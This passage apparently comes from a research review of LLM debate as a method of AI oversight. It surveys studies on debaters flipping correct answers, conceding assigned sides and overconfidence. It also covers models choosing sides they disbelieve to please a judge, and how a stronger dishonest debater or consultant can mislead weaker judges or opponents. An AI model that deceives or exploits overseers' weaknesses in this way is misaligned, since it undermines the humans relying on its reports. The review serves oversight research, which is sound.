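Suppose debaters disagree in 100 rounds, with at least one of them correct each time. If all of them are wrong after 20 of those rounds, the rate is 20 percent. A debater that gives up a correct answer does not count towards the rate if another debater is correct in the next round. The formula therefore misses some harmful flips, although the accompanying description says it measures individual debaters.

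Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade how far debaters echoed others without reasoning for themselves. Across debates on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, this score correlated strongly with the Negative Agreement Rate (0.902). They conclude that debaters lose correct answers mostly through superficial agreement. But the grader's instructions listed as a sign of sycophancy changing a response to match others without independent reasoning, so the two measures overlap by design. The debaters also had only 100 words for each explanation, which left little room to show that they had checked anything.

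The more informative test varied how agreeable the debaters were. The researchers wrote eight personas, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that values harmony above accuracy, and tried every combination of them in pairs of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwens scored between 81.98 percent, when both were peacemakers, and 83.87 percent, compared with 83.62 percent without personas. A Qwen and a Llama scored between 78.95 and 82.06 percent, compared with 81.00 percent without personas.

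From these and similar results on MMLU-Pro, Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and combative debaters. The evidence is thin. The Qwen and Llama pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers, and even then scored below the 85.50 percent that Qwen achieved alone. For the two Qwens, the best personas added only a quarter of a point, and the best of dozens of combinations will usually beat the baseline slightly by luck. Making debaters more agreeable lowers accuracy, but telling them to be less agreeable recovers little of the accuracy lost in debate. Either agreeableness explains only part of the loss, or a prompt cannot undo the agreeableness that training instilled.

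Wynn and colleagues used a prompt that promised debaters a payoff for correct answers, but it did not reduce harmful flips. The promise should have helped if models know the right answer and give it up only to be agreeable. The result is therefore evidence against that explanation, although models may simply ignore a promised reward.

Hao and colleagues told GPT-4o to change its answer only if it could name a concrete reason why the old one was wrong. When they used the answer key to select correct answers at high risk of being abandoned under peer influence, the instruction reduced the share abandoned from 52.7 to 39.1 percent. Without the key, they could only target the cases in which GPT-4o was most likely to follow a peer. In those cases, the instruction reduced both helpful and harmful changes, and accuracy did not measurably improve. Like training only on resisting persuasion, it made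 the model change its answers less often without making it better at telling good reasons from bad ones.

None of these experiments compares the same model before and after preference training. They show that prompts can make a debater more or less agreeable, but the claim that training caused its usual level of agreeableness rests mainly on research with human users.

### Cues about who is speaking

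A debater may also respond to who seems to have made an argument, which can be useful evidence. If two models have 60 and 80 percent chances of answering a two-option question correctly, and their errors are independent, the more accurate model is right about 73 percent of the time when they disagree. Deferring is therefore reasonable for a weaker model with this information, even before it reads the argument. A label that overstates the opponent's reliability would also lead the weaker model to defer, but without that justification.

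In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li study the most basic cue, which is whether a response is the model's own or a peer's. They remove the labels that show this, so a debater cannot favour an answer because of its source. They report that labelled debates show a bias towards peers far more often than a bias towards the model's own answer, and that removing the labels reduces the bias. This supports identity as a separate cause, since the arguments stay the same. However, a less biased debater is not necessarily more accurate, because it can still follow a bad argument.

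Peer identity cannot fully explain why models changed their answers in the experiments by Hao and colleagues. GPT-4o could distinguish its own answer from those of its peers, but the peers were labelled only "Agent 1", "Agent 2" and so on, and nothing in the prompt presented them as experts. The order of the peers also made little difference. On the difficult science questions, shuffling it changed the share of stable answers that GPT-4o gave up by less than two percentage points.

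### Growing surer and giving way

The evidence so far makes language models look easily swayed, but *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports what seems to be the opposite. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated six policy questions from assigned sides. After each of its three speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

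Only one side can win, so the two sides' ratings of their own chances of winning should average about 50. The average was 72.9 after the opening speech and rose to 83.3 by the end. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides finished with a rating of at least 75. When models debated copies of themselves, their average rating rose from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, it rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

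Part of the explanation is that the ratings measure how confident a debater is of winning, not whether it judges its answer to be true. A debater with an assigned side has to defend it and isn't invited to switch. It can rate its chances of winning highly even if it would judge the position wrong. In open-answer debate, however, a model's expected responses include changing its answer. Timing may also matter, because each model gave its rating just after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, when its own arguments were the most recent.

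High confidence also does little to keep a model from changing its answer. In experiments by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's average confidence in its first answer was 96.7 out of 100 when it later switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' choices, and 97.4 when it never changed. Bertalanič and Fortuna found equally inflated ratings at the end of their debates. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 97.9 on GSM-Hard, although only 56.1 percent of its answers were correct. The ratings seem to follow whichever position the model has just defended, so a model could be almost certain of one answer, drop it, and be almost certain of the next. This would explain why overconfidence and frequent concessions can occur together.

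Two of Prasad and Nguyen's variations fit this reading. Debaters prompted to consider why their opponent might win gained only about 3 points of confidence over the debate. Those told that their opponent was highly skilled, when it was actually a copy of the same model, gained 6.7 points instead of 11.1. Both prompts drew attention to the other side without changing the debaters' ability. But Prasad and Nguyen did not measure in either experiment whether less confident debaters would also concede more often.

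### Which causes apply to unequal debaters

Most of these experiments use copies of one model, so they can show that something causes models to change their answers, but not how much it contributes when a weak model debates a strong one.

Models may change their answers simply because they take a second look, and researchers have partly tested this explanation in debates between stronger and weaker models. In the mixed debates run by Nilayam and colleagues, this instability accounted for little of the weaker models' movement towards stronger ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried teams of five Qwens and five Llamas. Although Qwen is clearly the stronger model on MMLU-Hard, these teams scored 48.3 percent on it after debating and 51.7 percent after revising alone. The mixed-team results need caution because they come from a single run of 100 questions per task. That run may also have differed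 in some other way, since at least one member of the mixed team was right at the start on only 19.3 percent of the GSM-Hard problems, compared with 39.7 percent for ten Qwens and 45.3 percent for ten Llamas.

The effect of disagreement without supporting arguments is best documented among models of similar ability. Hao and colleagues, however, exposed GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus to the same anonymous majority, and GPT-4o gave up its correct answer more often (5.1 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent for Qwen3-Plus). They attribute this to differences between the two models but do not claim that ability is the reason. Mixed debates in which the weaker model sees the stronger one's full response do not separate the effect of the disagreement from the effect of the argument.

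The graded test comes closer to a real gap in ability when it comes to the content of arguments, because the newer GPT-5.4 wrote the wrong reasoning that GPT-4o read. Showing how much the writer's ability matters would require repeating the test with arguments from a weaker model.

Agreeableness is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Xu and colleagues varied it separately in the stronger and weaker members of mixed groups and found that it mattered more in the stronger members. Yao and colleagues paired Qwen and Llama models, but these were too close in ability for a comparable test, scoring 66.46 and 62.90 percent on MMLU-Pro when answering alone.

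Prasad and Nguyen told models about a gap in ability that did not exist, while most experiments with unequal models have a real gap but do not vary what the debaters know about it. A direct test of how cues about the speaker affect a model's answers would give the same weak model the same argument twice, attributed once to a named stronger model and once to an anonymous peer, and compare how often it gives way.

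## Debaters who concede the side they were assigned

The rules of an assigned-side debate require both debaters to keep the answers they were given. A debater with the wrong answer sometimes gives it up anyway, or points out the flaw in its own argument, which Khan and colleagues call self-defeating behaviour. The opponent may have had little influence on the concession, because the experimenters chose the answer and the debater may have judged it wrong from the start.

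### Why a debater gives up a false answer

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Khan and colleagues name training on human feedback as the likely cause of these concessions. This training promotes honesty because the answers people prefer are often correct. In a debate, the same model then has to make a convincing case for something false.

An assigned wrong answer is harder to defend on some questions than on others. A proof of a wrong answer has to contain an error, and a model that has inserted one to reach its assigned answer may later acknowledge it or simply concede. For this reason, Khan and colleagues consider exam-style datasets such as MMLU poorly suited to debate experiments with the models of that time.

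*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) gives examples of debaters conceding. People who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce, while GPT-4 Turbo debaters argued for each. One program counted the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) from 1 to 11. The correct output was 4 even and 6 odd, but one debater had to defend 10 even and 2 odd, which would mean 12 palindromes among 11 numbers. According to the judge, it claimed that even numbers are more likely to be palindromes, then on its next turn called this claim incorrect and admitted that its answer was implausible. In a debate about another program, a debater spent two turns arguing for its opponent's answer.

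Rein's group then switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to take part if anything in the prompt suggested misleading the judge. They removed all such wording, but on easy questions the model still often refused or argued for the correct answer. Harder questions reduced the problem, but the debater with the correct answer then made more mistakes.

Khan and colleagues also tried and failed to stop the concessions by changing the prompts. Small changes had unexpected effects. Rewording a small part of the prompt for consultants, who argue unopposed, led to concessions on a further 3 percent of all questions. Some changes that worked for Claude models did not work for GPT models. They advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong or that it should deceive the judge, because this makes it more likely to concede. They also recommend giving both debaters the same prompt.

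They solved this by choosing questions whose wrong answers are easy to defend. The science-fiction stories in their experiments are long enough to contain quotations that seem to support either side. Of the three wrong options for each question, they used the "best distractor", the one annotators had picked as most plausible. Debaters rarely conceded on these questions. The results therefore apply to falsehoods that some evidence seems to support, and may not carry over to a wrong answer in arithmetic.

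Another option is to use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to avoid lying or misleading. Khan et al. and Rein both expected such models to debate better, but neither tested one.

### How concessions inflate a judge's accuracy

Suppose the debater on the wrong side concedes in a share c of debates, and the judge then always picks the other answer. If the judge is right in a share a of the remaining debates, the measured accuracy is

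accuracy = c + (1 − c)·a.

With c = 0.3 and a = 0.6, the judge's apparent accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. When both debaters hold their positions, the judge is right only 60 percent of the time, so the concessions add 12 percentage points without any change in the judge's skill.

Concessions can also distort comparisons. If a new prompt raises c, the rate at which debaters concede when assigned the wrong answer, from 0.30 to 0.33, accuracy rises by 1.2 points, and a researcher might conclude that the prompt improved the debate. Comparisons between weaker and stronger debaters could go wrong in the same way. Stronger models know the correct answer more often, so they may also concede more often when assigned the wrong one. If c were 0.1 for a weak model and 0.4 for a strong one, accuracy would rise from 64 to 76 percent, even though the judge was no better at evaluating the strong model's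 arguments.

Excluding debates with concessions gives an estimate of a only for the remaining questions, which are harder than average if concessions are more common on easy questions. The formula assumes that the debater with the correct answer never concedes. If that debater concedes in 5 percent of debates and the judge accepts the concession, accuracy in the example drops from 72 to 69 percent.

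Khan and colleagues recommend using Elo ratings rather than the judge's accuracy to guide the development of debaters. The ratings average over both sides of a question, so a debater that always concedes when assigned the wrong side can win at most half of its debates, however much it raises the judge's accuracy. They also recommend that developers judge some debates themselves, since concessions are easy to spot in a transcript.

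Rein's two pilots show that high judge accuracy can be misleading. Judges were right in all ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second, compared with eight of ten debates in each. The samples are tiny. The experiment was meant to test whether debate protects people from experts who can fool them, but these consultants could rarely fool the judges. Rein concluded that the setting was invalid rather than that debate had failed, and the group dropped the project in that form.

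Accuracy that depends on concessions is weak evidence of how debate would work with a debater willing to argue for a falsehood. Oversight has to work for a model that has learned to win, or that has other goals served by the judge accepting a false answer. Conceding would not help such a model, so in the example, c would fall to zero and accuracy to 60 percent.

Training models to debate could stop them from conceding. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt with versions of Claude 2. The researchers first checked that the model would argue for wrong answers. They then trained it against itself, with a reward that rose with the judge's preference for its assigned answer and turned negative when the judge preferred the other one, so conceding lowered the reward. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play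 Improves Judge Accuracy*, also trained debaters to win, and language-model judges became more accurate. That improvement is better evidence for debate than one that comes from debaters conceding, because the training rewards a model for defending whichever side it has.

Khan and colleagues point out that if the debater on the wrong side always concedes, the judge is right 100 percent of the time. But this method is useless for questions without an answer key if the model doesn't know the answer either, because it then doesn't know which side should concede.

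### Arguing against one's own belief

A debater might keep to its assigned side but argue for it less convincingly because it believes the other answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for this effect. They note that lying requires believing that a claim is false. A debater that believes a wrong answer is not lying, and may defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the right one.

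To study belief separately from truth, the researchers used questions with no agreed answer, most of them about what to do in a moral dilemma. They put 300 of these to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers dropped any question on which a model's answer changed when they rephrased it, which left 145.

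Every pair of models then debated every question twice, swapping sides in between. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and the prompt included the rule "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance". Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each transcript twice, with the order of the debaters reversed the second time.

Overall, o3 had the highest Elo rating (110.7), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (12.9), while GPT-4o and Gemini had negative ratings. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. In a second version of the experiment, where the debaters spoke in turn, the difference was relatively small for o3 and Gemini but large for GPT-4o.

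Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own views may explain some of the gap. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5 percent of its verdicts, whichever model was defending it. Most models probably agree on some of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge in a criminal case should accept a bribe. If both debaters and Claude 3.5 Haiku think the bribe is wrong, the debater arguing against it will probably win even if the other argues just as well. Swapping sides makes the comparison between two models fair, but it doesn't remove this advantage when comparing one model's results on the two sides.

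A second test supports this doubt. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. If the models wrote better arguments for positions they rejected, poor arguments can't easily explain why they lost more often when defending those positions. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, as it seems to in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

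The models would also abandon their beliefs if it might help them win. Before some debates, one model chose which side to defend. When it knew that the judge was the kind of person who would disagree with it, it chose the side it didn't believe significantly more often than when it knew nothing about the judge. Training for honesty therefore doesn't stop models from arguing against their beliefs on questions of opinion. It may be harder for them to defend a plain factual error, but this experiment can't test that because its questions have no correct answers.

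### Making debaters keep a consistent line

Debaters can also stop disagreeing without either conceding. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried to prevent this in debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They thought that models trained to be truthful might use ambiguous wording to move towards the same position while describing it in different words.

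Every debate had two levels. In a debate on supersonic aircraft, the false general claim was that such aircraft had never existed. The debaters argued about a more specific question, the aim of United States policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research.

If the debaters had only the specific statements to defend, the one on the false side could say that the policy dealt with research as well as restricting flights, which would accept most of what its opponent said. Carro and colleagues instead required each debater to argue in line with the general claim that matched its statement. A debater who must maintain that supersonic aircraft never existed cannot accept that the government restricted a market for them.

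The rule keeps the two sides apart, but it also makes the dishonest debater defend a much bolder falsehood, which a judge may find easier to reject. An overseer could use the rule without knowing the correct answer, as long as it is clear which general claim goes with each specific one. But many questions, such as those asking for the result of a calculation, have no obvious general claim to attach to each answer.

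### Should debaters be allowed to concede?

All of these measures treat concessions as a problem, but forbidding them can deprive the judge of information. When an honest debater who knows the subject better than the judge says that its own answer is wrong, the judge learns the answer without having to follow the argument.

Debaters that keep arguing can also mislead the judge when both are wrong. In experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, two GPT-5 debaters each proposed a solution to a programming task. When neither solution was correct, the judge reached the right verdict only 11 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 62 percent after reading two separate consultancies. The confident exchange apparently led the judge to endorse one of the wrong solutions. A debater that noticed and admitted its own mistake might have prevented this.

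The main objection is that the judge cannot tell an honest concession from a capitulation. A weaker debater may give up a correct answer, as often happened in the open-answer debates, and then nobody is left to argue for it.

A short calculation shows when each side of this dispute is right. Suppose that, when the rules allow concessions, the debaters reach agreement in a share g of debates, and that a share r of these agreements are correct. The judge accepts every agreement, and picks the correct answer in a share j of the debates that stay unresolved. If j is also the judge's accuracy when concessions are forbidden, then

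accuracy with concessions = g·r + (1 − g)·j,

and the gain from allowing them is g·(r − j). Concessions help if an agreement between the debaters is more likely to be correct than the judge's verdict on a dispute. If 65 percent of agreements are correct, a judge who settles disputes by guessing gains from them, while one who is right 75 percent of the time loses.

### A test with debaters who try to agree

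*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this calculation and compares debate with a method called disagreement resolution in experiments. In disagreement resolution, two models first answer a question separately. On each of up to five turns, each model reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict, decides who has the stronger argument on each, and then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. The models aim to agree, or at least to find the point on which the dispute depends. A judge then reads their final positions and chooses an answer. In the debates, the models have to defend their first answers throughout.

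The experiments covered 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models was right at the start. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level problems. GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were the much weaker GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B.

Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2 percent after debate. Most of the difference came from GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, with which judges were right 67.6 percent of the time after disagreement resolution and 46.3 percent after debate. With GPT-4o and Claude, the figures were 56.5 and 52.2 percent. Debate was a weak baseline, because picking one of the two answers at random would have been right half the time. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better than with either method (59.3 percent) when each model argued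 its case without reading the other's.

Always accepting the stronger model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6 percent, more than either method. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a balanced sample, in which each model was right about half the time. On that sample, disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. It led to the correct answer in 59.6 to 76.5 percent of cases on GPQA and SuperGPQA, so the models tended to agree on the correct answer and not just on the stronger model's answer. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the scores with GPT-4o and Claude were 34.4 and 35.9 percent, which means the two models settled on the wrong answer more often than the right one.

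The judge had almost no influence on the result. Both pairs of debaters agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 agreements it was given. The outcome therefore depended on whether the debaters conceded mainly when they were wrong. The table shows how often each one adopted the other's answer on a turn when its own was wrong and when it was right. The percentages are calculated from the published shares of each kind of move.

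| Model | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 44 |
| GLM-4.6 | 69 | 59 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48 | 27 |

GPT-4o, the weaker member of its pair, conceded almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. Its concessions gave the judge no information except that Claude was usually more accurate. This is what the objection to concessions predicts. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more selective, and its pair had better results. Prompts made little difference. On GPQA, judge accuracy was 68.3 percent when GPT-4o was told to seek agreement and 66.7 percent when it was told to resist it.

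Jiang and colleagues then added GPT-4 as a stronger judge for the debates between GPT-4o and Claude, and ranked the three judges on each dataset by how well they did without help. Compared with debate, disagreement resolution raised accuracy by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lowered it by 3.7 points with the second strongest and 2.8 points with the strongest. One would expect this reversal if judges almost always accept an agreement, because a better judge can make use of a debate but adds nothing to an agreement it accepts. The evidence is limited because it comes from one pair of debaters, and the strongest judge lost less accuracy than the second strongest.

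The experiments also assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues write that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate and for disagreement resolution, but it seems to be a bigger problem for disagreement resolution. When concessions are allowed, a dishonest model can repeat its answer until the honest one gives in, whereas in a debate the honest model keeps arguing whatever its opponent does. A partner like GPT-4o, which gave up correct answers on 86 percent of turns, would usually give in soon.

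## Judging a debate between unequal debaters

Even if both debaters keep to their assigned sides, one may argue so much better than the other that the judge picks its answer whether or not it is correct. The usual argument for debate as a method of oversight rules this out by assumption. It has three premises:

- The two debaters are about equally able.
- A false claim is harder to defend than to refute.
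- The judge can recognise a refutation when a debater presents one.

If all three hold, a debater that lies leaves a flaw somewhere in its case, and an opponent of the same ability finds it. The judge could not have found the flaw alone but can recognize it once the opponent points it out. Irving and colleagues also make the opponent's task smaller than it is in competitive debating among people, where a speaker loses points for leaving an argument unanswered. In their game, the opponent only has to expose a flaw in one of the liar's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues add the condition that as models get better at arguing, their ability to refute has to keep up.

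### What goes wrong without equal ability

Even if finding a flaw is easier than hiding one, a much weaker debater may fail to find a flaw that a stronger one has hidden. Suppose a strong model defends a false result with a sixty-line proof that contains one subtle error. A weaker opponent knows the result is false but objects to a valid line, and the strong model answers the objection correctly. The judge has seen the proof survive an objection, and may trust it more than if there had been no debate.

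Some questions put the honest debater (with the correct answer) at a disadvantage even against an equal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a question whose answer is yes only if several separate facts are all true. The honest debater has to establish every one of them, while its opponent only has to avoid bringing them up. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes one or more rounds to explain away. If it keeps doing this, the judge may run out of patience and go with a first impression. A weaker honest debater would probably need even more rounds.

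A gap in ability does not cause this harm when the stronger debater is the honest one. The gap's overall effect on the judge therefore depends on how much a debater gains from having the correct answer and how much it gains from greater skill.

### A tournament of debaters

Khan and colleagues measured both in their 2024 paper, using models that have long since been surpassed. They entered 20 debaters in a tournament, all versions of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 or Claude 1.3 that differed in how much help they had writing speeches. Some wrote up to 32 drafts, from which another model picked the most persuasive, and some revised their speeches after reading a critique. Each debater met four others on 291 questions about the science-fiction stories, and each pair argued both sides of every question. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

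Each debater received an overall Elo rating and separate ratings for arguing the correct answer and the wrong answer. The Elo formula gives the expected chance of a correct verdict from one debater's correct-answer rating and its opponent's wrong-answer rating.

The models had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer. This advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings, so extra persuasiveness helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones. The result held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the same debates.

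The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The higher a debater's rating in the tournament, the more often the judge picked the correct answer in these debates. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, later found a similar relation among debating strategies written as prompts. The correlation between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.892, but this figure comes from a run with a small model and only ten questions.

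Khan and colleagues got their main results by having GPT-4 Turbo choose the best of 16 drafts. The table shows how often (in percent) judges who could not read the story picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Person | 60 | 78 | 88 |

These figures do not cover debates between unequal models, because Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy using debates between two copies of the same model. Different debaters did face each other in the tournament, but the organisers paired each one with the closest-ranked opponent it had not yet faced, and used the results to calculate ratings.

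Even when the debaters were copies of the same model, wrong verdicts usually involved poor arguing by the honest debater. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all the debates in which a human judge picked the wrong answer and noted every error that contributed. In 67 percent of these debates, the honest debater chose its quotations badly, often missing one that would have proved its answer or disproved a claim by its opponent. In 26 percent, it did not respond adequately to its opponent. In 25 percent, the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. A weaker model would presumably make the first two errors more often.

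In a further experiment, people judged debates by two models rated lower than GPT-4 Turbo, which had debated in the main experiment. On a scale where the plain version of Claude 2.1 is rated 0, GPT-4 Turbo had 141, the new version of Claude 2.1 had 79, and the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had −60. People were clearly less accurate after either new model's debates than after GPT-4 Turbo's. The results for the two new models were very similar, although their ratings were 139 points apart and Claude was only 62 points behind GPT-4 Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that people and language models are persuaded by different things, so a gap in ratings awarded by a model may look larger or smaller to a person.

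*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that judges were more accurate when skilled people debated than when weak AI systems did. But the two debaters were matched in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when only one debater is weak.

### A worked example

The Elo formula gives a rough answer. The following example uses assumed numbers and is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that having the correct answer is worth 100 points to either debater, and let G be the honest debater's lead in overall rating, which is negative if it is the weaker one. The chance of a correct verdict is then

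1 / (1 + 10^(−(100 + G)/400)).

For equal debaters, G is 0 and the judge is right in 64 percent of debates. Suppose one debater is 200 points stronger, about the gap between the GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo debaters that people judged. If the stronger debater is honest, it has a 300-point advantage and the judge is right 85 percent of the time. If the weaker one is honest, it is 100 points behind despite having the correct answer, and the judge is right only 36 percent of the time. When each is honest in half of the debates, the judge's mean accuracy is 60 percent.

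| Gap between the debaters (points) | Stronger debater honest | Weaker debater honest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 76% | 50% | 63% |
| 200 | 85% | 36% | 60% |
| 400 | 95% | 15% | 55% |

The mean falls slowly, so it understates the harm the gap does when the honest debater is the weaker one. If that debater is behind by more than the 100 points that the correct answer is worth, the judge does worse than a coin toss. This case matters more for oversight, because the debate is meant to catch a capable model that argues for something false.

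Using the mean also assumes that the stronger debater is right no more often than the weaker one. If models defend answers they chose themselves, the stronger one will usually be right more often. With a gap of 200 points and a stronger debater that is right in 65 percent of disputes, the judge's accuracy would be 68 percent. But a judge who knew which debater was stronger could be right 65 percent of the time just by accepting its answer. If the stronger debater were right in more than about 70 percent of disputes, this judge would be more accurate ignoring the debate.

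The example also assumes that both debaters argue to the end and are equally willing to argue either side, and that the judge has no information except the debate. It assumes that skill and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer add together however wide the skill gap is, which a tournament between closely ranked debaters can hardly test. It also assumes that this advantage is the same on every question, although it may be close to zero or negative on questions like those in the 2019 paper.

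Giving both debaters the same 100 points matters less. Khan and colleagues found that better debaters gain more from the correct answer, but if the stronger debater gained 150 points and the weaker one 50, the table would not change. (This holds if each debater's overall rating lies halfway between its two others, since half of each debater's advantage then counts in every debate.)

### When the weaker debater drops out

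As the gap grows, the judge's mean accuracy in the example approaches 50 percent, because the stronger debater eventually wins every time but is right only half the time. If the weaker debater concedes, accuracy falls to 50 percent at once, however small the gap. The debate is then effectively a consultancy, and the judge has to resist a one-sided case without help from an opposing debater.

Language models have been poor at recognizing when a consultant is wrong. In tests by Arnesen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time before they trained it to judge, although the consultant was right only half the time. People did better in experiments by Khan and colleagues, but in 74 percent of their wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the consultant had the wrong answer and they had failed to get the key evidence out of it. When a consultant produces no contrary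 evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it, whereas a capable opponent who had read the same story would know.

When Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate. Making a lone consultant more persuasive had the opposite effect, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than correct ones. A debate between unequal models lies between these two cases. If a developer improves only the stronger debater, the effect on the judge may come to resemble that of consultancy, but no one seems to have measured how wide the gap between the debaters has to be for this to happen.

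Evidence that the judge can check should give a weaker debater some protection, because a genuine quotation is equally good evidence however well the debater argues. Khan and colleagues found that judges were most accurate when debaters could present only quotations, less accurate when they could add arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. But the weaker debaters in the tournament were more likely to use invented or inaccurate quotations, so they would often have lost this protection.

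### Training a model against itself

A developer can avoid most of the problem through self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself. Arnesen and colleagues used self-play to train Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on questions about the same kind of stories. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. Then it debated its copy, and on each turn one side wrote two alternative speeches. The debate was continued to the end from each speech, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts then rated its confidence in each answer. Preference optimisation made the model more likely to write the speech that led to higher confidence in its side's answer. At this stage, no one told the model which answers were correct.

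During this training, the model's win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent. The judge's accuracy in debates between copies rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. A consultant trained the same way also became more convincing, winning 50 percent of verdicts instead of 36, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98 percent of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge, ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but its rankings of the consultants matched much less closely (0.51). The consultants had probably learned to exploit the original judge's weaknesses. This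 is harder to do in a debate, because unsupported claims look worse next to an opponent's evidence.

However, the results give little support to the idea that debate works through refutation. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the arguments, averaged over all versions of the models:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultancy | 68% |
| Two consultancies, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
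| Two consultancies, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides, even though the two consultants never saw each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for a reply, also helped the judge as much as debates with two. Either the debaters refuted each other badly or the judge gained little from their refutations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge on code and logic problems.

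A chance to reply to criticism may matter more when the judge cannot solve the problem alone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge did better with a critic's speech than without one, and better still when the first speaker could answer the critic. Training under the weakened judge with this reply led to nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge without the reply.

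If judges mainly compare the evidence on each side, a gap between the debaters may do less damage than the worked example suggests. A weaker debater would only have to find its best evidence and present it clearly, not win the exchange. But in the debates that people misjudged, the honest debater's most common mistake was failing to find and clearly present its best evidence.

### What can unbalance two copies

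In self-play, both debaters have the same weights, so the honest side learns whatever the dishonest side learns. Training against a fixed, weaker opponent lacks this safeguard and could reward tricks that work only because the opponent misses them. The identical prompts that Khan and colleagues recommend also help, since a difference in behaviour could reveal to the judge which debater has the wrong answer.

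Two copies of the same model can still be in unequal positions, because the knowledge they share may be more useful for defending one answer than the other. In 26 percent of the debates that people misjudged, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14 percent it depended on large inferences beyond the text. Debates between different models can have this imbalance as well as gaps in knowledge, which vary by subject.

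Speaking order can have the same effect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the study of moral dilemmas, found that the second speaker had an advantage when the debaters took turns. Khan and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write at the same time, as did Arnesen and colleagues. Language-model judges can also favour an answer because of its position in the transcript, so Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate twice, swapping the positions the second time.

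Finally, the copy with the wrong answer may argue unwillingly or concede. Unlike the others, this imbalance favours the truth.

### Tests with unequal debaters

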